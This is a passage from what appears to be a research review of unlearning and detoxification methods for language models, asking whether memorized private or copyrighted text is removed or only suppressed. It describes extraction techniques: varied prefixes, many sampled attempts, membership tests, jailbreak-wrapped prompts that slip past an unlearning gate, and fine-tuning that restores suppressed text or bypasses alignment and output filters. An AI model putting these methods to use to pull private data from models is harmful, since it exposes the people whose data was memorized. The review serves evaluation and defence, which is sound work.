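But leaving out the preferred text has an advantage. When Zhang and colleagues used DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, models also tended to say they did not know the answers to common-sense questions. With NPO and ordinary training on a retain set, the models answered other questions correctly and gave fluent but wrong answers about the authors they were supposed to forget.

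### Larger models

ParaPO's largest model has 8 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues note that larger models memorize more. Companies that run much larger models appear to rely on similar training. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues write in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that leading AI companies use alignment training, system prompts and output filters to prevent verbatim copying, but that further fine-tuning can get past all three.

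## Can editing internal directions or neurons remove a memorized sequence?

Editing a model's internals can stop it from reciting most of the memorized passages in a test, though ordinary-looking prose is the hardest to remove. The usual detoxification approach, which finds a direction that toxic texts share and suppresses it everywhere, does not transfer well to memorized text. Steering the model only at certain moments works better, as does deleting weights that matter more to the memorized passages than to other text.

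### Finding and removing a toxic direction

Each layer of a language model outputs a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A direction is a pattern of change in these numbers. Moving the activations along a certain direction makes the output more toxic, and moving them the opposite way makes it less so.

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Detoxifying Language Models via Toxification Reversal*, subtract a toxicity direction from the model's activations as it generates text. For every new token, they find this direction by running the prompt once after a phrase such as "The following text is toxic" and once after a polite counterpart, then taking the difference between the two sets of activations. They then run the plain prompt with that difference subtracted. In GPT-2 Large, toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 38% to 17.5%, and perplexity rose from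 11.3 to 13.1.

Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, change the weights once instead. Their method, ProFS, has four steps:

1. Run the model on pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts, and subtract the activations for the non-toxic text from those for the toxic one.
2. From each difference, remove the part that lies along μ, the average activation for the non-toxic texts.
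3. Use singular value decomposition to find the few directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ that account for most of what remains.
4. Project these directions out of the weight matrices that write a layer's output: $W_{\text{new}} = \big(I - \sum_i v_i v_i^\top\big)W$.

After the edit, the output of these matrices has no component along the toxic directions. If the toxic direction is (1, 0), a layer that would have produced (3, 4) now produces (0, 4).

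In GPT-2 Medium, two directions were enough, and the vocabulary tokens closest to them were mostly swear words. With 500 pairs of texts, the toxicity score fell from 48.0 to 26.8 and perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. DPO lowered the toxicity score only to 36.4 with 2,000 pairs. Step 2 was essential. Without it, the toxicity score fell to 9.9, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, because μ carries information about commas, articles and other frequent tokens.

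Another method cuts connections between a model's components instead of removing directions. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) describes GPT-2 Small as 158 components joined by 11,611 connections. It trains a mask to choose which connections to cut so that the loss rises on toxic text and stays low on ordinary text. Cutting 12 connections lowered the average toxicity score after toxic prompts from 0.453 to 0.328, while the loss on ordinary text rose only from 4.26 to 4.28. Weight subtraction did slightly worse on both measures (0.351 and 4.43). Most of the toxicity remained with either method.

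### Does a memorized passage have a direction?

Comparing many pairs of toxic and non-toxic texts can reveal a direction for toxicity because the pairs vary in topic but share that contrast. A single memorized passage doesn't provide such a set of pairs. Comparing it with a paraphrase would give a direction for its wording, but reciting the passage requires a different next token at every position, and one direction can hardly make all of those tokens less likely without affecting other text. A large set of memorized passages might share a direction for reciting in general, but suppressing it would probably also prevent quotations that users ask for, as ParaPO did.

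*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) contains the closest test of a concept-erasing method. One of its baselines is LEACE, which removes from the activations everything that a linear classifier could use to detect a concept. In small language models trained on Wikipedia text, some of which contained deliberate errors, LEACE reduced the share of altered sequences that the model reproduced only from 17.6% to 13.2%, and perplexity rose from 57.7 to 65.6. Weight subtraction reduced the share only to 16.8%. In models trained to continue number sequences, LEACE eliminated the memorized errors, but accuracy dropped from 97% to 74%.

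Suri, Anand and Bhaskar (2025), in *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering*, tested arbitrary directions on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often responds to one recognizable topic. In each of 100 runs, they randomly picked one of three layers, one of that layer's 131,072 features and a strength between −100 and 100. They asked the model for the opening lines of 40 well-known books and measured the longest series of tokens its answers shared with the real openings.

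Overlap dropped markedly only when the steering strength exceeded 50 in either direction, and no feature stood out. When Suri and colleagues steered the model towards San Francisco and asked for the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, it described a chilly morning in that city. They conclude that any strong enough steering disrupts recall. Their results don't rule out a special direction for memorized text, since a random sample of 100 from almost 400,000 features could easily miss one.

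Steering reduced quality considerably. Perplexity averaged 1.9 times its normal value. That average includes weak steering that hardly reduced recall, so the strengths that worked probably raised perplexity more. On a paraphrasing task, the METEOR score, which compares the output with a reference, fell from 33.6 to 21.9 with steering at layer 31 and to 13.9 at layer 9. Suri and colleagues nevertheless describe the degradation as minimal, and performance on several reasoning tests did stay close to normal when they steered at layer 31.

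### Steering only for certain prompts

Much of this damage comes from steering the model when there is nothing to suppress. Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, add a gate that decides whether to intervene. Their method, GUARD-IT, needs no training:

1. Group the forget set by topic with a sentence encoder, a small model that gives similar texts similar vectors.
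2. Average the main model's activations over each group, at a layer about a quarter of the way through the model.
3. When a prompt arrives, compare it with the centre of each group. If no similarity reaches 0.55, run the model normally.
4. Otherwise, average the activation vectors of the matching groups, remove the part that lies along the retain set's average, and rescale the result to a typical length. Call it $\hat v$.
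5. Subtract a multiple of $\hat v$ from the activations $h$, and restore their original length:

$$h' = (h - \alpha\hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha\hat v\rVert}$$

The last step changes only the direction of the activations, because changing their length can disrupt later layers. The table gives the results on MUSE.

| Corpus | Model | Verbatim | Knowledge | Leakage | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
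| News | Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8% | 55.2 |
| News | Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0% | 55.0 |
| News | GUARD-IT | 19.9 | 0.7 | −1.0% | 55.3 |
| Books | Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | −57.5% | 66.9 |
| Books | Retrained | 14.3 | 28.9 | 0.0% | 74.5 |
| Books | GUARD-IT | 10.6 | 0.5 | −25.5% | 69.6 |

Steering reduced verbatim copying to roughly the retrained model's level on both corpora without any loss of utility, which neither weight subtraction nor gradient ascent achieved. But it also removed far too much knowledge. The steered model answers almost no questions about the forgotten texts, although the retrained model can still answer many of them from general knowledge.

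The clean separation on the news data is surprising because the forget and retain sets are both BBC articles, which a gate that recognizes topics should often confuse. Many small groups might explain it, but the test is worth repeating.

Both the gate and the steering contribute to GUARD-IT's results. On TOFU, applying a single vector to every prompt reduced a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's utility to zero. When Turani and colleagues kept the gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse, the forgetting score on the smaller forget set was only 0.13, compared with 0.68 for GUARD-IT. This score depends on the probability of the true answers, which the instruction hardly changed. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would show whether the vector's direction matters or whether any large change is enough, as in Suri and colleagues' experiment.

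The gate also examines only the user's prompt, so a passage that appears in the middle of a story on an unrelated topic would not open it. On direct questions about the authors to be forgotten, it opened only 86% of the time, and 74% when the questions were placed inside common jailbreak prompts. Turani and colleagues acknowledge that the passages stay in the weights.

### Steering only at certain tokens

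Zhang, Shang and Li's own method, Gated Subspace Steering, decides token by token. To find the tokens that matter, they compare the model with a reference model that knows the same kind of text but has seen less of the passages, such as an earlier version from the same training run:

$$\omega_t = \log\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the model's probability for the true token at position $t$, and $q_t$ is the reference model's probability for the same token.

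In "My phone number is 555-6789", both models predict "is", so ω is near zero there. Only the model that memorized the number predicts its digits, so ω is large for them. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the top tenth of positions accounted for 30% to 89% of the total positive difference.

Zhang, Shang and Li compute two directions from these positions. The probe $u$ responds strongly to activations there, and the steer $v$ lowers the probability of the true next token. During generation, the program no longer needs the reference model. It subtracts $\beta(u^\top h)v$ from the activations only when the size of $u^\top h$ exceeds a threshold. Using separate directions makes sense because recognizing recitation and interrupting it are different tasks.

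The method was tested on Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the share of test sequences that the model completed exactly fell from 89.3% to 7.0%, but perplexity rose from 19.5 to 29.2. That is a large decline in prediction quality for a method meant to leave most tokens untouched.

Steering was less effective on heavily repeated text. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on personal records and scored on how many it reproduced in full. When the training data contained three copies of each record, steering cut the share reproduced from 77% to 1%, but a utility score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. With eight copies, the steered model still reproduced 84% of the records. Requiring the probe to exceed its threshold at two tokens in a row preserved more utility, but the model then reproduced every record with eight copies.

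### Neurons and individual weights

A neuron is a single unit within a layer, and removing it cuts all its outgoing connections. Since most neurons take part in many computations, deleting individual weights should disrupt the model's other abilities less. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* (Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues, 2024) compares five methods that remove neurons with six that remove weights, and finds that removing weights is better at eliminating memorized sequences.

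The best method overall was BalancedSubnet, one of their own. It learns a yes-or-no mask over the model's weights. The training objective favours weights important for reproducing the memorized sequences and penalizes choosing weights that also matter for other text. The method then sets the chosen weights to zero. Without the penalty, the same procedure (Subnet) selected weights that the rest of the model also needed.

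The table gives results for Pythia. Each cell shows the share of sequences still memorized, followed by perplexity. The last row comes from Zhang, Shang and Li.

| Method | What it changes | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 53.5% / 22.0 | 89.3% / 19.5 |
| Slimming | Neurons | 31.9% / 23.2 | 58.0% / 20.1 |
| Activations | Neurons | 8.9% / 27.9 | 7.1% / 25.5 |
| Greedy | Weights | 4.4% / 32.4 | 1.4% / 34.6 |
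| Subnet | Weights | 9.9% / 30.1 | 3.2% / 29.4 |
| BalancedSubnet | Weights | 9.1% / 23.0 | 6.5% / 22.7 |
| Gated Subspace Steering | Activations | 6.9% / 28.3 | 7.0% / 29.2 |

Editing weights instead of neurons does not guarantee fewer side effects, since the greedy search raised perplexity more than either neuron method did. The penalty for disturbing other text seems to matter at least as much as the choice between weights and neurons. BalancedSubnet removed about as much memorization as steering did, with a far smaller rise in perplexity. It took under four minutes on the larger model, compared with ten hours for the greedy search.

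Zhang, Shang and Li report very different figures for BalancedSubnet. In their run on the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 86.7% of the sequences remained memorized. The original model's scores are identical in both papers, so the difference probably comes from the settings they chose for the edit. In one test on small models, they also report the same memorization and accuracy, to two decimal places, for two unrelated methods, which suggests a copying error. Their figures for other methods, including LEACE, therefore need some caution.

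BalancedSubnet closely resembles the method that Li, Davies and Nadeau used against toxicity. Both methods learn which parts of the model to cut while balancing unwanted text against ordinary text. This approach works for both memorization and toxicity, probably because it doesn't require the unwanted texts to have anything particular in common.

### Why ordinary-looking text resists isolation

Many experiments on memorization plant strange sequences in the training data, but these are easier to remove than ordinary text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained one model on 100 short stories and another on 100 stories with strings of random tokens attached, repeating each set 128 times. They also trained both models on 20,000 other stories that appeared once each. They then looked for the neurons responsible for the repeated text and removed them.

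Integrated gradients, a standard localization method, removed the random strings with little damage to the model. It was much less effective on the natural stories and did more damage. Memorizing a plausible story apparently uses the neurons that the model needs to write any story. Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified network, that gradient descent does not reach a solution that separates memorization from general ability.

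Confining memorization to chosen neurons from the start doesn't solve the problem either. When repeated stories could change only one set of neurons and all other stories could change only the rest, the model learned more slowly. Removing the first set afterwards still harmed the model, because the remaining neurons had come to depend on that set's output.

Their solution, memorization sinks, keeps 70% of the neurons in part of each layer active for all text. Each training document also activates its own fixed selection of the remaining 30%, which is the same for every copy of the document. Training on other documents rarely overwrites what these neurons store, so details specific to the document build up there. After training, developers delete the whole 30%. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the deletion closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories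 and the loss on new ones, and the models still benefited from the repetition. However, the method cannot help with a finished model, because developers have to build in the sinks before training. They also have to recognize repeated documents.

These findings seem to conflict with BalancedSubnet's success on text from the Pile. The results may differ because Ghosal and colleagues measured loss, while Sakarvadia and colleagues counted exact completions, which a single changed token prevents. Ghosal and colleagues also tested only methods that remove neurons. Running BalancedSubnet on their repeated stories and measuring the loss would help explain the difference.

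### An objective that did not transfer

*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested transfer in the other direction, from unlearning to detoxification. It started with RMU, a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. RMU trains a model so that its activations on the forget set move towards a random direction while those on other text stay the same. A modified version outperformed earlier methods at removing such knowledge in three of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but the same objective reduced toxicity by only 2 to 3%.

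An objective that targeted toxicity directly reduced it by 6 to 24%. At several layers $i$, they trained a linear classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic text, which gives a toxicity direction $d_i$. They then trained the model to minimize

$$\sum_i \big(h_i^\top d_i\big)^2$$

on toxic text, where $h_i$ stands for the activations at the last token. The sum is zero when the activations at every chosen layer are perpendicular to the toxic direction there. Directions from different layers had little in common, especially in the early layers, and changing only one or two layers had almost no effect. Their main experiments therefore changed nine layers, spread across the model.

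The choice of objective could matter just as much for memorized text, which Atil and colleagues did not test. The objective for dangerous knowledge seems better suited to a single passage than the other one, because it scrambles the activations without requiring a shared direction. The evidence from nearly verbatim answers is mixed, though. RMU removed too much in the *Unmerge* experiment on TOFU. In Turani and colleagues' tests on a small Gemma 4 model, a variant of RMU barely worked, raising the forgetting score only from 0.06 to 0.12, compared with 0.56 for a retrained model.

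The toxicity objective needs a classifier, and a classifier trained on one passage could learn the passage's topic. A classifier trained on thousands of memorized and unmemorized passages from the same sources might learn a direction for recitation at each layer. Testing it on passages outside its training set would show whether such a direction exists.

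## Is the memorized text removed or only harder to bring out?

Researchers who have looked closely have usually found that unlearning makes memorized text harder to bring out but doesn't remove it. Most of these tests covered dedicated unlearning methods, and very few covered methods that came from detoxification. But studies of how models become less toxic suggest that detoxification also leaves the unwanted material in the weights.

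### Why private text needs a stricter standard

Suppressing memorized text makes it less likely to appear, while removing it means nobody can recover it from the weights. For toxicity, suppression may be enough, because the goal is fewer bad outputs. If a chatbot insults one user in 100,000 instead of one in 100, its developer has solved most of the problem. It hardly matters that the model retains the words, which it needs anyway to translate or moderate insults.

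With a private phone number, a single recovery is a failure. If each output contains the number with probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each attempt has a 0.001 probability of extracting the memorized text, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of extracting it at least once. Cutting the probability per attempt from 0.1 to 0.001 would be an excellent result for toxicity, but it would not stop anyone who can query the model thousands of times.

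For copyrighted text, the standard depends partly on whether the law treats the model itself as a copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two conflicting decisions. A Munich court found in November 2025 that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy. US courts had not yet faced the question. If a model contains a copy, duplicating its weights could infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the text, although a fair use defence might apply.

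Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is straightforward to extract. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the cases they discuss.) Under that approach, strong suppression could have legal value even if the text remains in the model. But when a developer publishes the weights, suppression also has to withstand whatever users do to the model.

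### How preference training routes around toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked inside GPT-2 Medium before and after direct preference optimization (DPO) had made it less toxic. Part of each layer adds up 4,096 stored vectors:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ stands for the current activations, and each vector $v_i$ has a key $k_i$ that determines when the layer uses it. The function σ leaves large positive values of $x \cdot k_i$ nearly unchanged and shrinks negative values close to zero. If $x \cdot k_i$ is 2, the layer adds about 1.95 times the vector, and if it is −1, about −0.16 times. Some of these vectors make swear words and insults more likely.

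DPO lowered the toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose from 21.7 to 23.3. The toxic vectors barely changed, but many tiny changes elsewhere in the network shifted the activations so that they no longer matched the toxic keys. When Lee and colleagues enlarged the keys of just seven toxic vectors, toxicity rose again to 0.458 and perplexity stayed the same.

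Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model encourages this kind of solution, because small changes spread over many weights preserve most of what the model learned in pretraining. ParaPO also uses DPO and may likewise bypass memorized text without removing it, since a model trained with its copying switch could still recite on request. However, Lee and colleagues studied only toxicity in one small model.

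### A direction that marks memorized text

Detoxification methods that remove a direction work only if the unwanted texts share that direction, and memorized passages do seem to share one. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained linear classifiers to tell memorized passages, mostly software licences and boilerplate, from paraphrases. They tested each classifier on a passage left out of its training. With eight passages in Pythia-70M, the classifiers were 99% accurate at the last layer.

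But removing the direction for memorized text did not stop the model from reciting it. When Rupa and Andy projected the direction out of the activations at one layer, the tokens of the memorized passages became at most 11% less likely. By contrast, Lee and colleagues lowered GPT-2's toxicity from 0.453 to 0.245 by subtracting the direction their toxicity classifier had learned. The direction for memorized text apparently indicates that a passage is familiar but does little to produce it.

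Training works better than projection. Rupa and Andy trained the model until memorized passages and their paraphrases had similar values along this direction at every layer, much as Atil and colleagues had done with toxicity directions. This made a typical memorized token about 26 times less likely, while perplexity on other text rose from 191 to 216. A classifier could still tell the memorized passages from the paraphrases, so training also seems to suppress the memorized text rather than remove it.

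The classifiers also kept working after dedicated unlearning. In Pythia-70M, accuracy at the last layer was 93% both before unlearning and after gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO). This is weaker evidence that the text survives than it may seem, because a randomly initialized Pythia, which cannot have memorized anything, showed nearly three fifths of the average effect in one test, and because recognizing a passage is easier than reciting it.

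Rupa and Andy got a more convincing result from a tiny model they trained to imitate one that had never memorized their test secrets. The tiny model almost completely stopped producing the secrets, but the classifier still reached 92%, compared with 66% for the model it was imitating.

### What happens when the prefix changes?

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested three ways to make GPT-Neo 125M unlearn memorized passages: gradient ascent, the sparse fine-tuning used by Stoehr and colleagues, and neuron pruning. For each passage, they prompted the unlearned model with the original 50-token prefix and about 1,000 variants of it, some longer or shorter and others with a word replaced by a similar one. The table shows the longest exact match with the 50-token continuation, averaged over passages.

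| Method | Original prefix | Longer or shorter prefixes | Prefixes with a replaced word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 23 tokens | 36 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Neuron pruning | 4 tokens | 14 tokens | 11 tokens |

For gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning, the share of passages that the model reproduced in full rose from 22% to 56% when the prefix was varied. This comparison favored the varied prefixes because it counted only the best result out of many, but a determined user can also make many attempts. Pruning was more robust to these changes, though the pruned model often responded to them with repetitive text.

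Huang and colleagues also investigated why so many prefixes work. They continued training the same Pythia checkpoint twice, once with new passages mixed in and once without. In the 160-million-parameter version, the model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the other had memorized. Many tokens in a memorized passage depended only on nearby words and not on the prefix, as a closing bracket depends on the opening one. A model may therefore store only part of a passage and fill in the rest using its general ability to write, in which case other prefixes could still bring out the passage after the model unlearns its response to one.

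This could favour methods such as ParaPO and Kassem's rewards, which also reduced copying of passages outside their training data and so did not depend on particular prefixes. But neither has been tested with many variants of each prefix.

### Can later training bring the text back?

Developers often fine-tune a model again after unlearning. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used NPO to unlearn the MUSE news articles and books, then fine-tuned the models on six unrelated tasks. The table gives verbatim memorization scores, with those of MUSE's retrained models for comparison.

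| Training after NPO | News | Books |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Topics of news stories | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| Logical relations between sentences | 32.5 | 8.6 |
| Paraphrase detection | 33.5 | 9.6 |
| School mathematics | 35.4 | 9.7 |
| Pronoun puzzles (WinoGrande) | 57.3 | 2.9 |
| *Before unlearning* | 58.4 | 99.8 |
| *Retrained without the text* | 20.8 | 14.3 |

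On news, training on pronoun puzzles reversed nearly all the unlearning. The puzzles can't have taught the model the BBC articles, so the information must have remained in its weights. This was the worst of the six cases, but three others also raised the score well above the retrained model's. On books, every score stayed below the retrained model's, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why the two corpora differ so much. However, knowledge of the books rose from 0 to between 32 and 38, somewhat above the retrained model's 28.9.

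They propose adding a penalty to the unlearning objective $\ell_u$:

$$\ell_u(\theta) + \lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_w\, \ell(w \circ \theta; D)\big|_{w=1}\Big\|^2$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and $w$ is an artificial multiplier on the model's output. The second term is large if a small change in $w$ would change the loss on an unrelated dataset $D$. Penalizing it is meant to make later fine-tuning less likely to disturb the unlearned state. With a mathematics dataset as $D$, verbatim memorization on news stayed at or below 2.1 after each of the six tasks. But this model learned less from the pronoun puzzles, reaching 59% accuracy instead of 67%.

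The same paper gives a reason to test weight subtraction this way. In an experiment on hazardous knowledge, NPO moved the weights in almost the opposite direction to ordinary fine-tuning, with a cosine similarity of −0.92 (−1 would be exactly opposite). Later fine-tuning partly reversed that movement. Weight subtraction moves the weights in a single direction, and adding $\lambda\tau$ back would undo it exactly. Unrelated fine-tuning might undo some of it if it happens to move the weights in the direction of $\tau$.

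#### Training on the text itself

A harsher test trains the unlearned model on the forgotten text. Rupa and Andy did this in a May 2026 testbed, using a model with only 810,000 parameters that had memorized a short secret. They edited the model to suppress the secret, but it returned within one to three training steps.

This is weak evidence that the secret had survived, because the training data itself contains the secret. Even the unedited model, which had already memorized the secret, took two steps to count as having recovered it, so differences of a step or two mean little. A better test would compare the edited model with a similar model that was never trained on the secret. If the edited model learned it much faster, some trace had probably remained.

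Their results were better when they trained the edited model on background text without the secret. The probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% for all 50 steps. This edit therefore withstood unrelated training, at least in a tiny model, whereas NPO often did not on MUSE news.

### When forgetting goes too far

Pushing a passage's probability down as far as possible can also fail, because an abnormally improbable passage stands out. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou demonstrated this with a membership test, which tries to tell whether a text was in the training data. For each text $x$, they made several altered copies $\tilde{x}_1, \dots, \tilde{x}_n$ by masking some words and having another language model fill the gaps. The test flags the text as training data if

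$$\left|\,L(x) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\tilde{x}_i)\right| > \gamma$$

where $L$ is the model's loss and γ is a threshold. Suppose the copies have an average loss of 3.0. An unseen text might have a loss of 2.9, a difference of only 0.1. A memorized text with a loss of 0.5 stands out by 2.5, and an over-forgotten one with a loss of 9.0 stands out by 6.0.

They ran the test on GPT-Neo 1.3B with 128 Enron e-mails from its training data and 128 texts from a separate collection of chat dialogues. At a threshold with no false positives, the test detected 60% of the e-mails before unlearning and 90% after gradient ascent. Unlearning made it easier to tell that the e-mails were in the training data. The e-mails and chat dialogues also differ in style, which may have helped the test, but style alone can't explain the increase.

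This test requires a candidate text and access to the model's probabilities, so it does not reveal an unknown passage by itself. Someone could still use it to confirm that a particular person's e-mails were in the training data, or to choose between several guesses at a private detail.

SGA, which stops unlearning a sequence once its score is low enough, did better than gradient ascent in a related comparison. The difference between a text and its altered copies was usually below 0.5 for unseen text. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, 19 unlearned sequences were in that range after SGA and none reached 4. After gradient ascent, 7 were in that range and 16 reached 4 or more.

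Bărbulescu and Triantafillou did not run these tests on weight subtraction or TAU. Their only related evidence is the count of extractable sequences, which mixes scores that are too high with scores that are too low. Generation-time methods can also overshoot, as Who's Harry Potter did on MUSE news.

### Why one greedy output understates the risk

Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of a passage's first token from 0.99 to 0.45 and raises another token's to 0.50. Suppose also that the model still completes the passage whenever it produces the original first token. Greedy decoding always picks the other token, so the measured extraction rate is zero, but sampling still produces the whole passage in 45% of attempts. This could easily happen with methods that train mainly on the point where the model first departs from the original text.

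Probabilistic extraction avoids the problem by computing how likely the exact continuation $z$ is after a given prefix:

$$p_z = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t \mid \text{prefix}, z_{<t})$$

A single run of the model over the true text is enough to calculate it. Near-verbatim extraction also counts every continuation $v$ that differs from $z$ by at most ε edits:

$$p_{z,\varepsilon} = \sum_{v:\ \mathrm{dist}(v,z)\le\varepsilon} P(v \mid \text{prefix})$$

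Llama 1 13B assigns a probability of 14.3% to the exact ending of the *Great Gatsby* passage. Over ten attempts, there is a 79% chance of seeing that ending at least once and a 99% chance of seeing it or one of the two near-copies.

Adding up the probabilities of every near-copy is impossible, and estimating a probability of 0.001 by sampling can take about 100,000 outputs. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper and colleagues keep only the most probable partial continuations at each step, typically 20. They then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original. The total is a lower bound on the risk and takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. In one example, the bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples.

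A model can retain a clear trace of a text but give it such a low probability that the text is almost impossible to extract. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compare a book from the training data with a newer book by the same author. They count a passage as memorized only if the model gives it a higher probability than any passage of the newer book, after removing quotations that the model might have seen elsewhere.

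By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But within 100,000 attempts per passage, one could reliably extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% counting near-copies. The least probable memorized passages would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to extract.

Unlearning could make passages impractical to extract while leaving them memorized, so failing to extract a passage doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it. Such suppression might satisfy a publisher worried about a chatbot's answers, but later fine-tuning could make the passages extractable again.

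For samples of text, Cooper and colleagues turn the same comparison into a statistical test. They rank the passage's score among those of $N$ similar passages that the model has never seen:

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of unseen passages scoring at least as high}}{N + 1}$$

If the passage ranks above all 99 unseen passages, $\hat p$ is 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence of memorization. One could adapt the test to unlearning by also checking whether the passage ranks unusually low, which would catch over-forgetting. The experiments in both papers used ordinary models, so they do not show how much risk remains after weight subtraction or any other unlearning method.

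### Extraction from aligned production models

Commercial chatbots have had far more training for good behaviour than any model in the unlearning experiments, but that training does not reliably prevent the extraction of memorized text. Lemley and Cooper cite studies in which researchers extracted verbatim training text from production models, and work from 2026 in which they obtained near-verbatim text from books. In the Munich case, song lyrics appeared in ChatGPT's answers.

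These findings show that extraction is possible for some works, but not that it is common in everyday use. They are also weak evidence about any single method, because companies combine several protections and an outsider who extracts a passage usually can't tell which one failed.

### Which problems are specific to detoxification methods?

Gradient ascent failed when prefixes were changed and also suffered from over-forgetting, while NPO failed after later fine-tuning. Both are dedicated unlearning methods, so these failures give no reason to prefer such methods to those borrowed from detoxification.

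DExperts-style decoding and copy filters leave memorized text in the model, and ParaPO's copying switch is designed to preserve the ability to recite it. Weight subtraction changes the weights, but anyone who obtains the task vector can reverse the subtraction, so a developer should protect or delete the vector as carefully as the forget set.

The prefix tests by Huang and colleagues, the fine-tuning tests by Wang and colleagues and the relearning tests by Rupa and Andy did not include weight subtraction, TAU, DExperts-style decoding, Kassem's rewards or ParaPO. The most similar method they tested is NPO, which is derived from DPO. MUSE's privacy test included subtraction, but only in a run that left the memorized text almost intact, so the result is not evidence about successful subtraction.

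A first test of weight subtraction would be fairly easy to run, because Bărbulescu and Triantafillou used GPT-Neo 125M, as did Huang and colleagues. One could apply subtraction to that model, try to extract the text with the varied prefixes, then fine-tune the model on an unrelated task and measure extraction again.
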